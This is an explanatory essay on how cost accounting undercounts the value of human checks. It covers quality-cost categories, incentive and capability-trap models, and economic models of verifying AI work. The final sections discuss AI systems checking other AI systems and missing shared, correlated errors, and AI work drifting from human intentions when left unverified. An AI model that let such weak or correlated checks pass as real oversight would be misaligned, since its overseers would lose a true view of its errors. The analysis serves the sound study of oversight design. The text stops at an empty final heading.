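# How cost accounting shapes which human checks are automated away

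## How a human check appears in the accounts

A human check is a step where a person reviews, reconciles, inspects or approves work before it takes effect. For example, a second clerk reads an insurance claim before the insurer pays it, or an inspector examines a casting before it leaves the factory. These checks cost wages, so organisations have long tried to use fewer of them by trusting the first worker, checking only a sample, or automating the check.

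Cost accounting traces an organisation's spending to the units and activities that caused it, so that managers can plan and control it. When a firm removes a reviewer, the salary drops out of the department's next monthly report. This is a visible saving, meaning a cost reduction that appears promptly in the accounts of the unit that made the cut. The mistakes that the reviewer would have caught produce a diffuse error cost, which falls in later months on other departments' budgets or on many customers. This difference raises the suspicion that firms automate away checks they would have kept had they seen both the saving and the error cost. Confirming it would require evidence of how firms behave, in addition to how they record costs.

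### Salaries, cost centres and overhead

Most sizeable organisations divide themselves into units and make one manager responsible for each unit's finances. OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers*, a chapter of an accounting textbook, calls this responsibility accounting. The manager of a profit centre answers for revenue and costs, while the manager of a cost centre answers only for costs, so superiors judge a cost centre by what it spends and not by the revenue it produces or the harm it prevents. Many review teams would fit the textbook's description of a discretionary cost centre, where the link between spending and output is also unclear, as in a personnel or accounting department.

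The textbook's example is a fictional department store. In a snowy December, its cleaning department went $980, or 5.2%, over budget. Wages accounted for $500 of the excess, largely overtime for shovelling, and much of the rest went on salt, mops and cleaning supplies. A cost-centre report counts all of this as unfavourable. But the work also let customers walk in safely, and the children's clothing department, a profit centre, took in $29,200 more than planned. Neither department's report connects the extra spending to the extra revenue. The senior managers made the connection themselves after asking why spending had risen and remembering customers' compliments, and they praised the head of cleaning. A cost-centre report therefore doesn't force managers into a bad decision, but they have to look elsewhere to find the benefit of the spending.

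A reviewer's pay is recorded in the same kind of line. Under accrual accounting, accountants record a cost when the organisation incurs it rather than when it pays, so the cost of December's reviewing appears in December's report. OpenStax's *Describe the Effects of Various Decisions on Performance Evaluation of Responsibility Centers* gives wages as an example of a controllable cost, meaning one a manager can influence. The chapter's *Summary* adds that managers should answer only for costs they control. This is fair to managers, but it can go wrong when one unit's error shows up in another. If a wrong decision on a claim leads to three telephone calls, the wages of the people who answer them are charged to the call centre's budget, and its head has to explain them.

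A prevented error does not appear in the accounts. Bookkeepers record transactions and obligations, and an error that a reviewer stops creates neither, because the wrong payment never goes out. Putting a figure on the error means estimating what would have happened without the check. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman, who wrote it, had carried out more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes, and concluded that most organisations reward people who rescue a troubled project over people who prevent trouble.

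Overhead can make the saving from removing a human check look larger than it is. Overhead consists of costs, such as rent and computing, that serve many units at once. Accountants divide these costs among the units by formula, often in proportion to labour cost. Suppose that a firm charges its departments 25 cents of rent for every dollar of wages. A department that cuts $800,000 in wages by dismissing reviewers is then charged $200,000 less rent. The firm still pays the same rent and the other departments absorb the difference, so the saving looks a quarter larger than it is. Godfrey, in *Making Money by Working Smart*, a column for quality managers, calls many of these formulas out of date or plain wrong. He says accounting systems grew up to serve tax authorities, shareholders, the law and the running of separate parts of the business, and nobody designed them to maximise profit.

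Companies' published accounts will soon give investors more detail on wages. A company may sort its operating expenses by nature (materials, staff, depreciation) or by function (cost of sales, research), and under the second method salaries are included in broader lines. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/338* (2026) brings a new international standard, IFRS 18, into EU law for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. Companies that report by function will have to disclose employee benefits in total and within each operating line. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains that public companies in the United States must break their expense lines down into five categories, including employee compensation, for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2026. *FASB Releases Standard Improving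 Disclosures on Income Statement Expenses* (Sibayan, 2024) quotes the chair of the American standard-setter as saying that the project was among investors' highest priorities.

Neither rule has a category for the cost of mistakes. The closest is the IFRS 18 requirement to disclose write-downs of inventory, which will cover some of a manufacturer's spoiled goods but not a claims office's mistakes, because the office has no inventory. The missing category probably has little effect on any one team of reviewers, since department heads work from internal budgets.

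### The four quality costs

Engineers and accountants have tried since the 1940s to put checking and error into one framework. Sadkowski and Jedynak, in *Quality Management and Accounting in Service Industries*, trace the effort to American war production, where defect rates reached 80%. In 1946 General Electric proposed the first division of quality costs, into preventing errors, controlling for them and paying for defects. In 1961 the quality theorist A. V. Feigenbaum split the cost of defects by whether they were found inside or outside the firm. The resulting four categories are still standard. The table below defines them roughly as the American Society for Quality does on its reference page *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, and the last two columns apply them to a claims office.

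| Quality cost | Meaning | In a claims office | Where it lands in the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Spending to keep errors from arising | Training, clearer forms | Training and computing budgets, mixed with other spending |
| Appraisal | Spending to find out whether work meets requirements | Reviewers | Wages in the claims department |
| Internal failure | Cost of errors found before delivery | Redoing a claim that a reviewer sent back | Ordinary wages, seldom separated out |
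| External failure | Cost of errors found after delivery | Refunds, complaints, lost customers | Partly in claims, partly in other budgets, partly nowhere |

A human check is an appraisal cost, and ordinary accounts capture it best when it is somebody's whole job. When workers check their own output as they go, the cost is absorbed into production, and firms rarely count that time, according to an article in Quality Magazine, a trade publication. Managers who believe they track quality costs are mostly tracking the expenses of the quality department, according to the same article. A firm that measures quality costs this way lowers its recorded costs when it dismisses its inspectors.

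The theory is not entirely consistent in how it classifies inspection. The text of ASQ's page lists appraisal with the two kinds of failure as a cost of poor quality, but the description of its chart groups appraisal with prevention as a cost of good quality. Joseph Juran, a founder of the field, put inspection among the "bad" costs in a 1989 classification reported by Sadkowski and Jedynak, because a firm with perfect products and processes could avoid it. That is true, but removing the inspectors from an imperfect firm does not improve its processes.

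The accounts record more of the cost of external failure than critics sometimes suggest, because international rules let a firm record a cost before it pays, as a provision. CPA Ireland's *Accounting for Provisions and Contingencies* (2017) gives three conditions: the firm has a present obligation from a past event, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. Refunds and repairs often qualify. IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* includes a shop known for refunding dissatisfied customers, which must book its best estimate of the refunds to come. IAS Plus' *IAS 37 — Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* explains that a firm with a large number of small cases weights each possible cost by its probability and books the expected total.

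The accounts don't record consequences that fail these conditions. A customer who wastes an afternoon on the telephone usually has no claim on the firm, and one who moves to a competitor has none. Estimates also rely on experience. The manufacturer in the IFRS Foundation's warranty example estimates future claims from past ones, but when a firm has just removed a check, its past claims date from when the check was still working.

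The costs left out of the accounts may be large. Crandall and Julien, in *Measuring the cost of quality*, find that conventional accounting systems record many parts of the cost of quality but seldom combine them, and that no accounting system includes lost sales. Snieska, Daunoriene and Zekeviciene (2013), in *Hidden Costs in the Evaluation of Quality Failure Costs*, separate the visible costs of external failure (complaints, returns, warranty work, discounts, fines) from the hidden costs of lost goodwill and damage to image and brand. They write that many organisations calculate only the visible costs. Sadkowski and Jedynak cite two estimates from the early 2000s that hidden quality costs are more than three times the visible ones.

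It would be unwise to rely on that multiple, because a cost that nobody records has to be estimated, and published totals vary widely. Crandall and Julien put the cost of poor quality at 5% to 35% of sales in manufacturing and 25% to 40% in services. *Tracking hidden quality costs in a manufacturing company* describes one firm where researchers helped introduce quality costing and found that a significant portion of the quality costs had been hidden. But a manager cannot use one manufacturer's hidden costs, or an industry average, to judge whether a particular team of reviewers is worth what it costs.

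"External failure cost" and "external cost" mean different things. An external failure cost comes from an error found after delivery, and the firm itself often pays it, as with a warranty repair. An external cost, in economics, falls on people outside the organisation, whether or not the organisation knows of it. Quality theorists have long recognised external costs. In 1978 Frank Gryna listed losses that fall on users, and the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi built his approach on the social costs of poor quality. "Hidden" is also ambiguous, since Sadkowski and Jedynak apply it both to costs that a firm records badly and to errors that nobody ever discovers. A firm might know exactly what its mistakes cost its customers and still pay none of it. Better accounting would help the firm see costs it had missed, but would give it no financial reason to care about those that other people pay.

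### An invented example: the claims office

An invented claims department, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, handles 100,000 claims a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong. Ten reviewers, who together cost $800,000 a year, read every claim and catch 1,400 of the errors. Their catch rate, the share of errors reaching the check that it finds, is 70%. The verification cost, the cost of establishing whether a piece of work is correct, is $8 a claim. Each missed error costs the department $150 in refunds, other parts of the firm $250 in complaints handling and lost business, and the customer $500. The example assumes that correcting a caught error is free, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

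If the office removes the reviewers, 1,400 more errors a year get through. The department saves $800,000 in wages and pays $210,000 more in refunds, or $150 per error, for a net gain of $590,000. The firm as a whole loses $400 on each extra error, or $560,000 in total, and is still $240,000 ahead. Including customers' losses, each extra error costs $900, or $1,260,000 in total, which leaves the firm and its customers together $460,000 worse off. The review is worth its cost if an uncaught error does more than about $571 of damage ($800,000 divided by 1,400). Of the three per-error figures, only the $900 that includes customers' losses is above that.

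The first change to the numbers raises the hidden cost elsewhere in the firm from $250 to $500 an error. The second keeps the original costs but replaces the office's reviewers with an automated check that costs $100,000 and catches 1,200 errors.

| Change from the present arrangement | Department | Firm | Firm and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reviewers | +$590,000 | +$240,000 | −$460,000 |
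| Remove them, hidden cost $500 | +$590,000 | −$110,000 | −$810,000 |
| Replace them with the automated check | +$670,000 | +$620,000 | +$520,000 |

With the higher hidden cost, the firm loses $110,000 a year, while the department responsible reports the same gain as before. This case best fits the suspicion about accounting, because complete figures would have shown that automating the check was against the firm's own interest.

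Replacing the reviewers with the automated check is the right choice, because it saves the office $700,000 and lets through 200 more errors, which do $180,000 of damage. Keeping all ten reviewers behind the software would cost $800,000 in wages and prevent only $720,000 of harm, even if they caught all 800 errors it misses. Three reviewers, at $240,000, would have to find 267 of the 800 to cover their wages. If they read 30,000 claims at random with their old catch rate, they would find about 168, so they would need some idea of which claims to read. They would find even fewer if the software tended to miss the same errors that people miss.

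The favourable result depends on treating all errors as equally expensive. If the 200 additional errors were unusual and cost more than $3,500 each on average, the replacement would lose money.

Narrow accounts can also lead a manager to reject software that prevents more harm than it costs. Compared with no check at all, the software prevents $1,080,000 of harm, of which $180,000 is refunds in the department. If the software cost $200,000, a manager judged only on the department's costs would do best to have neither reviewers nor software.

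The accounts can also overstate the saving at first. Removing the reviewers raises the department's annual refunds from $90,000, on 600 errors, to $300,000, on 2,000. If the department bases its first refund provision on past experience, it will book $90,000 and report a saving of the full $800,000 until the extra refund requests come in.

### Four links and three rival explanations

The claim that cost accounting leads organisations to cut too many checks is a chain, and each link could fail separately:

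1. Organisations record the savings from removing a check better than they record the errors that follow.
2. Managers act on what the accounts record.
3. As a result, organisations remove checks whose benefits exceed their costs.
4. When an organisation does record the errors, its decisions change.

Accounting practice supports the first link well. Wages appear in the accounts in full and on time, refunds appear in part, and lost customers do not appear. The second link is much less secure. The department-store managers looked past their report, and although they are fictional, real managers also hear complaints and talk to colleagues. But Repenning and Sterman describe the harm from production pressure as "delayed, gradual, and diffuse", and argue that managers seldom trace it to its cause. Accounting experiments have directly tested how managers judge preventive spending. Establishing the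 third link requires knowing what the missing errors cost, which the ordinary books leave out. Establishing the fourth requires cases in which somebody started counting those costs, and few firms appear to produce regular quality-cost reports.

When a firm removes a human check and harm follows, the reason may be that people outside the firm bear the cost, rather than that its records are poor. In the first version of the claims office, the firm gains $240,000 by dismissing its reviewers, and it would gain the same amount with perfect records. The problem is an external cost rather than an accounting failure if the firm would still remove the check with full information. In that case, a better report will not save the check, but a rule that makes the firm compensate its customers might.

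The check may also have been of little value. If the ten reviewers had caught fewer than about 889 of the 2,000 errors (44%), removing the reviewers would have been right even with the customers' losses included. Some reviews are nominal and catch almost nothing, because the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Others lose their purpose as the work improves. According to Crandall and Julien, most researchers expect inspection costs to fall along with failures. In early models of quality cost, the cheapest level of quality was short of perfection, because past a certain point preventing another error cost more than the error did. A firm that lets some errors through may therefore have calculated its costs correctly.

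Finally, a budget target may have forced the cut. A department head who has to find $500,000 by the end of the year may know what the reviewers prevent and still dismiss them, because they are the largest controllable expense in the budget. Repenning and Sterman saw something similar at firms whose improvement programmes had begun to work: cost and schedule pressure soon tempted many of them to downsize or raise targets, which drained resources from the programmes. The department head would learn nothing new from a report on the cost of errors. The report could help only if it reached the people who set the target and they were willing to count a loss in next year's complaints budget against a saving in this year's wages.

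## Incentive and delay models of cutting checks

Accounts that leave out prevented errors do damage only if managers act on them, and two models explain why managers might. In a 1991 economic model, managers neglect error prevention because their employer can't measure it and so can't reward it. In a 2001 model from management research, the harm from neglect arrives so late that managers don't connect it with what they did.

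### The multitask model

In economics, a principal is someone who hires another person, the agent, but can't observe everything the agent does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, such as schoolteachers. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The same model applies to a claims manager who divides her effort between cutting costs and preventing errors when only the cost savings appear in the accounts.

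| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ | The manager's effort on cutting costs and on preventing errors |
| B(t₁, t₂) | The benefit to the firm; B₁ and B₂ are the extra benefit from one more unit of each effort |
| C(t₁, t₂) | The burden of this effort on the manager, in money; C₁ and C₂ are the extra burden from one more unit of each |
| C₁₁, C₂₂ | How fast C₁ rises with t₁, and C₂ with t₂ |
| C₁₂ | How fast the extra burden of one task rises with effort on the other; positive if the tasks compete |
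| x = t₁ + ε | The recorded saving, made up of effort and luck (ε, which averages zero) |
| σ₁² | The variance of ε, or how much luck matters |
| r | How strongly the manager dislikes risk |
| α₁, β | The manager's pay is α₁x + β, where α₁ is the incentive rate and β a fixed salary |

The manager adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals the pay it brings. For cost cutting, this means C₁ = α₁. Error prevention brings her no pay, so she stops where C₂ = 0, the point up to which she would willingly work without a reward. This can be a fair amount of effort, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point.

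Knowing how she will respond, the firm picks the rate that maximises B − C − ½rα₁²σ₁², the joint gain to the firm and the manager. The last term is the cost of making her pay depend on luck. The salary β only divides the gain between them. The best rate is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much error prevention the manager drops for each extra unit of cost cutting. The numerator is the value of that extra unit minus the value of the error prevention it displaces. The denominator is larger, and the rate lower, when savings depend more on luck, the manager dislikes risk more, or her effort responds less to pay.

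Suppose the next hour of cost cutting is worth $100 to the firm, the next hour of error prevention is worth $150, and each extra hour of cost cutting displaces half an hour of error prevention. The extra hour of cost cutting then brings the firm a net $25. Leaving luck aside, the firm should pay the manager $25 for that hour, compared with $100 if the tasks did not compete. If the hour displaced two thirds of an hour of error prevention, the best rate would be zero. If it displaced more, the best rate would be negative, which would mean paying the manager to save less. She could collect this payment by wasting money, so the firm would do better to set the rate at zero.

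But the rate should go up if one task makes the other easier. Studying why claims go wrong might help a manager spot waste, in which case C₁₂ is negative and rewarding savings also encourages error prevention.

In the extreme case, the manager has a single pool of attention and doesn't mind how she uses it. Any reward for savings, however small, then draws all her attention away from errors. If preventing errors is essential to the business, the firm should pay her a fixed salary and tell her how to divide her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder offered a bonus would hurry and be less courteous and careful, and the contract can't measure those qualities.

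Removing a check differs slightly from shifting effort. A manager can dismiss ten reviewers in an afternoon, which raises both the recorded saving and the number of errors. But a strong reward for recorded savings still makes the decision more attractive to her, whatever its effect on errors. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a related result by the economist George Baker. When an accounting system gives the wrong weights to different contributions to profit, the employer's best response is again to weaken the incentives.

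A firm that knows what its books leave out would reward cost cutting less, which weakens the case for blaming accounting for excessive cuts. In the simplest version of the model, with quadratic effort costs, constant marginal benefits and no luck, the best reward rate α₁ produces exactly as much cost cutting as the firm would choose if it could measure both tasks. The manager still does too little error prevention, because it earns her nothing, but she cuts costs too much only if the firm has set α₁ too high.

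Firms seem to weaken incentives in some settings. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on fast-food chains, where franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. An employed manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the chain. This evidence suggests that companies don't always reward whatever they can measure, though it concerns restaurants rather than human checks.

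### Why rewards for savings might be too strong

To set the right rate, the firm has to know what error prevention is worth, which ordinary accounts don't show. If the firm in the example believed that an hour of prevention was worth $50 instead of $150, it would set the reward at $75, three times the correct rate. In this model, poor accounting can therefore cause excessive cuts by misleading the people who design the incentives. A firm that knew its figures were incomplete could allow for that.

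A chief executive who sets a department's targets must in turn satisfy shareholders, who see quarterly earnings more clearly than the quality of claims handling. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) cites a survey in which 78% of finance chiefs and chief executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. It also describes the economist Jeremy Stein's argument that investors who see profits fall can't tell whether managers are investing or failing, so managers sacrifice larger future profits to raise current ones and look competent. Each level of the company may therefore respond sensibly to the level above and still reward savings too strongly.

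Promotion can have the same effect as a bonus, because a manager on a fixed salary still has a strong reason to cut costs if her next job depends on doing so. Organisations that reward the rescue of troubled projects also promote the rescuers, and Repenning and Sterman expect these "war heroes" to favour others like themselves.

The firm's B₂ leaves out external costs, such as customers' losses in the hypothetical claims office. Even a perfectly informed firm would therefore choose a rate that is right for itself but rewards savings more than its customers would like.

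One alternative the model offers to weakening everybody's rewards is to give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A separate quality department works roughly like this. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that firms can't always separate quality from output, since a worker can always trade care for speed. Separation also keeps reviewers' attention on checking but doesn't protect their jobs, because a senior manager who has to reduce spending can easily cut a review team with its own budget.

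A firm could instead forbid managers to remove a check without approval. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret much bureaucracy as this kind of reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. Rahmandad and colleagues favour adding a superior's judgement to the numbers. They cite General Electric under Jack Welch, which assessed managers on behaviour such as customer focus as well as on financial results. Using this approach for checks requires a superior who can recognise good error prevention without a reliable figure for it.

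### The capability trap

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on the hours spent working and on capability, which is how much good work a process yields per hour. Capability builds up through training, maintenance and the removal of faults, and decays with neglect. The model does not require a bonus or a conflict of interest.

Suppose that the claims office is falling behind its weekly target. Four feedback loops determine what happens next:

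1. **Work harder.** The manager presses staff to process more claims. They work overtime and take shorter breaks, output rises at once, and the gap closes. The gain lasts only as long as the extra effort.
2. **Work smarter.** The manager has staff find out why claims go wrong, rewrite a confusing form or learn a better method. Output rises later, but each subsequent hour of work is more productive.
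3. **Reinvestment.** Higher capability makes the target easier to reach, which frees time for further improvement. The loop also runs in reverse. Lower capability widens the gap, and staff then give up improvement time to catch up, which lowers capability again.
4. **Shortcuts.** Staff skip training, documentation or maintenance and spend the time on claims. Output rises immediately because capability has not yet had time to fall.

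The shortcuts loop makes neglect tempting. Repenning and Sterman write that supervisors who postpone preventive maintenance often enjoy a "grace period", when they spend less on maintenance and get more output from machines that would otherwise be idle. Breakdowns increase only later, as the equipment wears, and the supervisors then fall behind again and have even less time for maintenance. The capability trap is this combination of shortcuts and reinvestment running in reverse.

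Repenning and Sterman simulated one hypothetical process twice from the same starting point. In the first run, staff shifted time from improvement to work, and output rose, then sank below its original level as capability eroded. In the second run, staff shifted time towards improvement, and output dipped before settling permanently higher. The published graphs have no numerical scale, so they show the order of events but not how long a grace period lasts. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for improving simple machines in a workshop and at several years or more for product development.

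The results of pressure can mislead managers, so they may not recognize this problem even after several rounds. In one of Repenning and Sterman's illustrations, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and demands more effort. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours of output and concludes that the workers had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When capability later falls, the manager mistakes this for another drop in effort and applies more pressure. Workers make the problem worse when they hide their shortcuts.

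The model fits human checks imperfectly. Removing a reviewer produces a grace period, because the savings arrive before most of the error costs. But the extra errors begin immediately, whereas neglected machines deteriorate gradually. Capability falls only if the reviewers also helped improve the work, such as by telling clerks about their repeated mistakes.

Reviewing can itself keep an office in the capability trap. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, distinguish correcting defects from removing the problems that cause them, and the two compete for the same staff. An office that uses all its spare time to catch and redo bad claims may never fix the form that produces them. Moving some reviewers to that job would increase errors at first but reduce them later. The trap is therefore a reason to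 reinvest the savings from a removed check in prevention, but not always a reason to keep the check.

### Evidence for the trap

The case studies behind the 2001 model came from industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. Repenning and Sterman combined interviews and observation with company records. The cases are good evidence that the pattern occurs, but they can't establish how often cutting preventive work leads to decline, because Repenning and Sterman studied improvement programmes rather than a random sample of cost cuts.

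In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace such results to cost cutting that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Maintenance managers still had to repair broken equipment, so they cut planned maintenance. More equipment then broke down, and repairs took up more of the mechanics' time. Du Pont later ran a programme to restore planned work. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted it by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. Some of the difference could have other causes, such as keener managers at the plants that adopted the programme.

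Maintenance costs at BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme before they fell, so a manager judged on those six months would have seemed to be failing. The average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

The 2002 study uses 64 interviews to compare two programmes under the same executive at an American car maker's electronics division. One programme cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other tried to reform product development and largely failed. Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference to delay, since the factories saw results within months while development projects took more than three years. They predict that organisations are more likely to fall into the trap when improvements take longer to pay off, when more other things change in the meantime, and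 when staff have less slack. They acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from two programmes in one firm, and that interviews after the event are subject to hindsight bias.

The trap may extend to public services. Landry and Sterman discuss the Washington, DC, metro in *The Capability Trap*. A former general manager there recalled that two thirds of staff missed safety training because their managers wanted them elsewhere, and a federal review in 2015 found that the system had missed or fallen behind on maintenance and inspections. Landry and Sterman present their cases as a first assessment rather than definitive evidence, and warn that not every downward spiral is a capability trap. For example, a utility that loses customers, raises prices to cover its fixed costs and then loses more customers is not in one.

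Many firms cut preventive spending without obvious harm. Rahmandad and colleagues explain this with a model in which capability has a tipping point. A firm that stays above it can cut investment in a bad year and recover. If capability falls below it, revenue drops, the firm cuts investment again to protect its earnings, and capability falls further. In one pair of simulations, the same firm following the same rule recovered from a 25% shock to revenue but collapsed after a 30% shock.

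The percentages depend on the model's settings, but they show how experience can mislead. A manager whose firm survived several mild downturns by cutting a little deeper each time concludes that cutting works, but cannot know how close the firm came to failing. Looking at other companies may not help either. In the simulations, the firms that cut aggressively and survived were disproportionately the lucky ones, and they had steady revenue and above-average returns.

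### Telling the two explanations apart

Either model could explain why a company dismisses its reviewers and later regrets it. Both predate today's AI systems, and economists have since built models specific to AI output. But rewards and delays matter whether a person or a program does the work.

The multitask model depends on an outcome that the firm can't measure. In that model, delay alone does no harm, because a firm that can trace late errors to their source can hold back part of a manager's bonus until the complaints are in. The capability trap depends only on delay, because even if every error eventually appeared in the books, managers could still blame it on something more recent. Garicano and Rayo, in *Why Organizations Fail*, similarly distinguish people who don't want to act in the organisation's interest from people who lack the information to do so. They treat short-termism as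 a multitasking problem, whereas Repenning and Sterman describe talented and dedicated managers who misread what they see.

The models make different predictions in the following situations, all of which assume pressure to meet a target.

| Situation | Multitask model | Capability trap |
|---|---|---|
| The firm records errors and charges them to the responsible manager, but a year late | No excessive cuts, if her pay waits for the result | Excessive cuts, and more of them as the delay grows |
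| Managers see errors at once, but the firm can't measure them for pay | Excessive cuts if the firm rewards savings strongly | Few excessive cuts |
| Savings bring no bonus or promotion, and errors appear late | No excessive cuts | Excessive cuts |

The car maker's two programmes can't show which model is right, because they differed in both measurement and delay. The factories had extensive data on production times and quality, while product development had little. Repenning and Sterman plausibly attribute the shortage of data to the long delays, but that means the failure fits both models.

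A better test would use an organisation that records all its errors and pays managers on the eventual total, where some errors surface within a week and others after a year. If managers made good decisions about checks on the fast-surfacing errors but cut too many checks on the slow ones, poor measurement could not be the reason. The test would require managers who expect to stay long enough for the late errors to affect their pay, because a manager who is about to leave has no more financial reason to prevent late errors than unmeasured ones. Such organisations are probably rare, which is one reason to look at laboratory experiments on the delayed effects of quality spending.

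Managers' forecasts would also help distinguish a badly designed bonus from a capability trap. A manager responding to the bonus should be able to predict the extra errors and make the cut anyway, while one in a capability trap would expect few extra errors and be surprised.

The remedies also differ between the two models. If managers cut checks because no one measures the resulting errors, counting those errors and tying managers' pay to the count should change their decisions. But the count may arrive too late for anyone to learn what caused the errors if the problem is delay. Du Pont dealt with delay by turning its maintenance model into a role-playing game that compressed months of plant operation into a few hours, and about 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Players who cut planned maintenance kept costs low for a while, then saw their plants break down before the game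 ended.

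## Economic models of verifying AI work

AI has made many kinds of work much cheaper to produce, but someone still has to check whether the work is right. Three economics papers from 2026 model how firms and workers respond. In the basic versions of these models, decision-makers know the costs and risks they face, so the models can show whether organisations would check too little even with good accounts.

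### The verification gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They line up tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. For the task at position i, the costs of automating and verifying are

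c_A = i / K and c_H = w · t / S

Here K is computing power combined with recorded knowledge, w is the checker's wage, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. Computing power can keep growing, which lowers c_A for every task. People need time to gain experience, so c_H falls slowly, if at all.

A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task when the cost of verification, c_H, is below B, the most it will spend on checking. If the wage is $40 an hour, S is 4 and B is $100, the firm can afford to verify work whose quality becomes clear within 10 hours. The two limits divide work into four regimes, shown here with illustrative examples.

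| Regime | Can AI do it cheaply? | Can people afford to verify it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A short piece of code |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A ten-year investment plan |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | A plumbing repair |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing which basic research to fund |

The verification gap, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap, is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 of 100 kinds of task, and people can afford to verify 50, including 30 of those 40. The gap is −10 percentage points, but AI still does ten kinds of task that nobody verifies. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues attribute the danger to the unverified tasks rather than to the gap.

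Suppose AI can do 40 kinds of task and people verify 30 of them, or 75%. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80 kinds. If people can then afford to verify 45, they verify more kinds than before, but the verified share falls to 56%.

With experience and budgets held constant, more computing power can only increase the number of verified tasks, so the verified share of automated tasks falls only if the newly automated tasks are harder to verify than the earlier ones. Catalini and colleagues also expect the share to fall as firms deploy more AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), partly because reviewers' hours are limited. For example, a team that can read 30,000 claims covers 30% of 100,000 claims but only 10% of 300,000.

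The other reason is that experience may erode. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If AI takes on half of the routine work and nobody adds practice to replace it, experience eventually halves. The firm in the example could then afford to verify only work whose quality becomes clear within 5 hours.

These results come from assumptions rather than data. The model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that AI displaces the work people learn from. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This finding is consistent with the assumption about displaced work, but it doesn't measure people's ability to check work.

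The core model holds the wage fixed, so experienced checkers cost less per task because they work faster. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their speed, so experience makes checking more expensive. Taken literally, the extension implies that losing experience would make checking cheaper, the opposite of the core result.

The most questionable assumption is probably that the cost of verifying depends on t, the time until the outcome is known, rather than on the minutes spent checking. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker stays responsible until then. This seems reasonable for an investment plan, but a claims reviewer can compare a claim with the policy in ten minutes, even if a wrongly refused customer takes a year to complain. If the cost depended on the time spent checking, many tasks would move out of the Runaway Risk Zone.

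### When AI checks AI

Human checking is expensive, so firms have a reason to use a second AI system instead. In the model, the cost of AI checking falls towards zero as computing power grows, so every task eventually comes within the checking budget and the measured share of verified work rises. But two systems with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and the check misses these correlated errors.

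Catalini and colleagues express the damage through alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the AI's work follows what people intended. With constant conditions, alignment settles at

T / (T + η · κ · G)

where T is the human time spent on steering and checking, G is the verification gap when it is positive, and η is how quickly unverified work drifts from people's intentions. The penalty κ is 1 when people do the checking and much larger when AI does. With T and G both at 0.3 and η at 1, alignment is 0.5 under human checking. If κ is 5 under AI checking, alignment falls to 0.17.

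Catalini and colleagues assume that κ is large and don't estimate it. The formula also gives this result only if G is the true gap. If G were the measured gap, AI checking would reduce it to zero, and the formula would give perfect alignment however large the penalty.

A hypothetical claims office shows the effect more directly. An AI system decides 100,000 claims and gets 2,000 wrong. Human reviewers read 60,000 of the claims, chosen at random, and catch 70% of the errors in them, or 840. The office then replaces the reviewers with an AI checker that reads every claim. The checker catches 90% of ordinary errors, but only 10% of those that occur because both systems misread the policy in the same way. If 80% of the errors are of the second kind, the checker catches 520. The share of claims counted as verified has risen from 60% to 100%, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 42% to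 26%.

If fewer than 60% of the errors were shared, the AI checker would catch more than the reviewers did. Correlated error alone therefore does not justify keeping a human check. The office needs to know how far the two systems' errors overlap. An ordinary test might not reveal this, because staff who planted ordinary errors would measure a 90% catch rate for the AI checker. The office also needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, which researchers have measured in trials elsewhere.

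### Workers who skip the check

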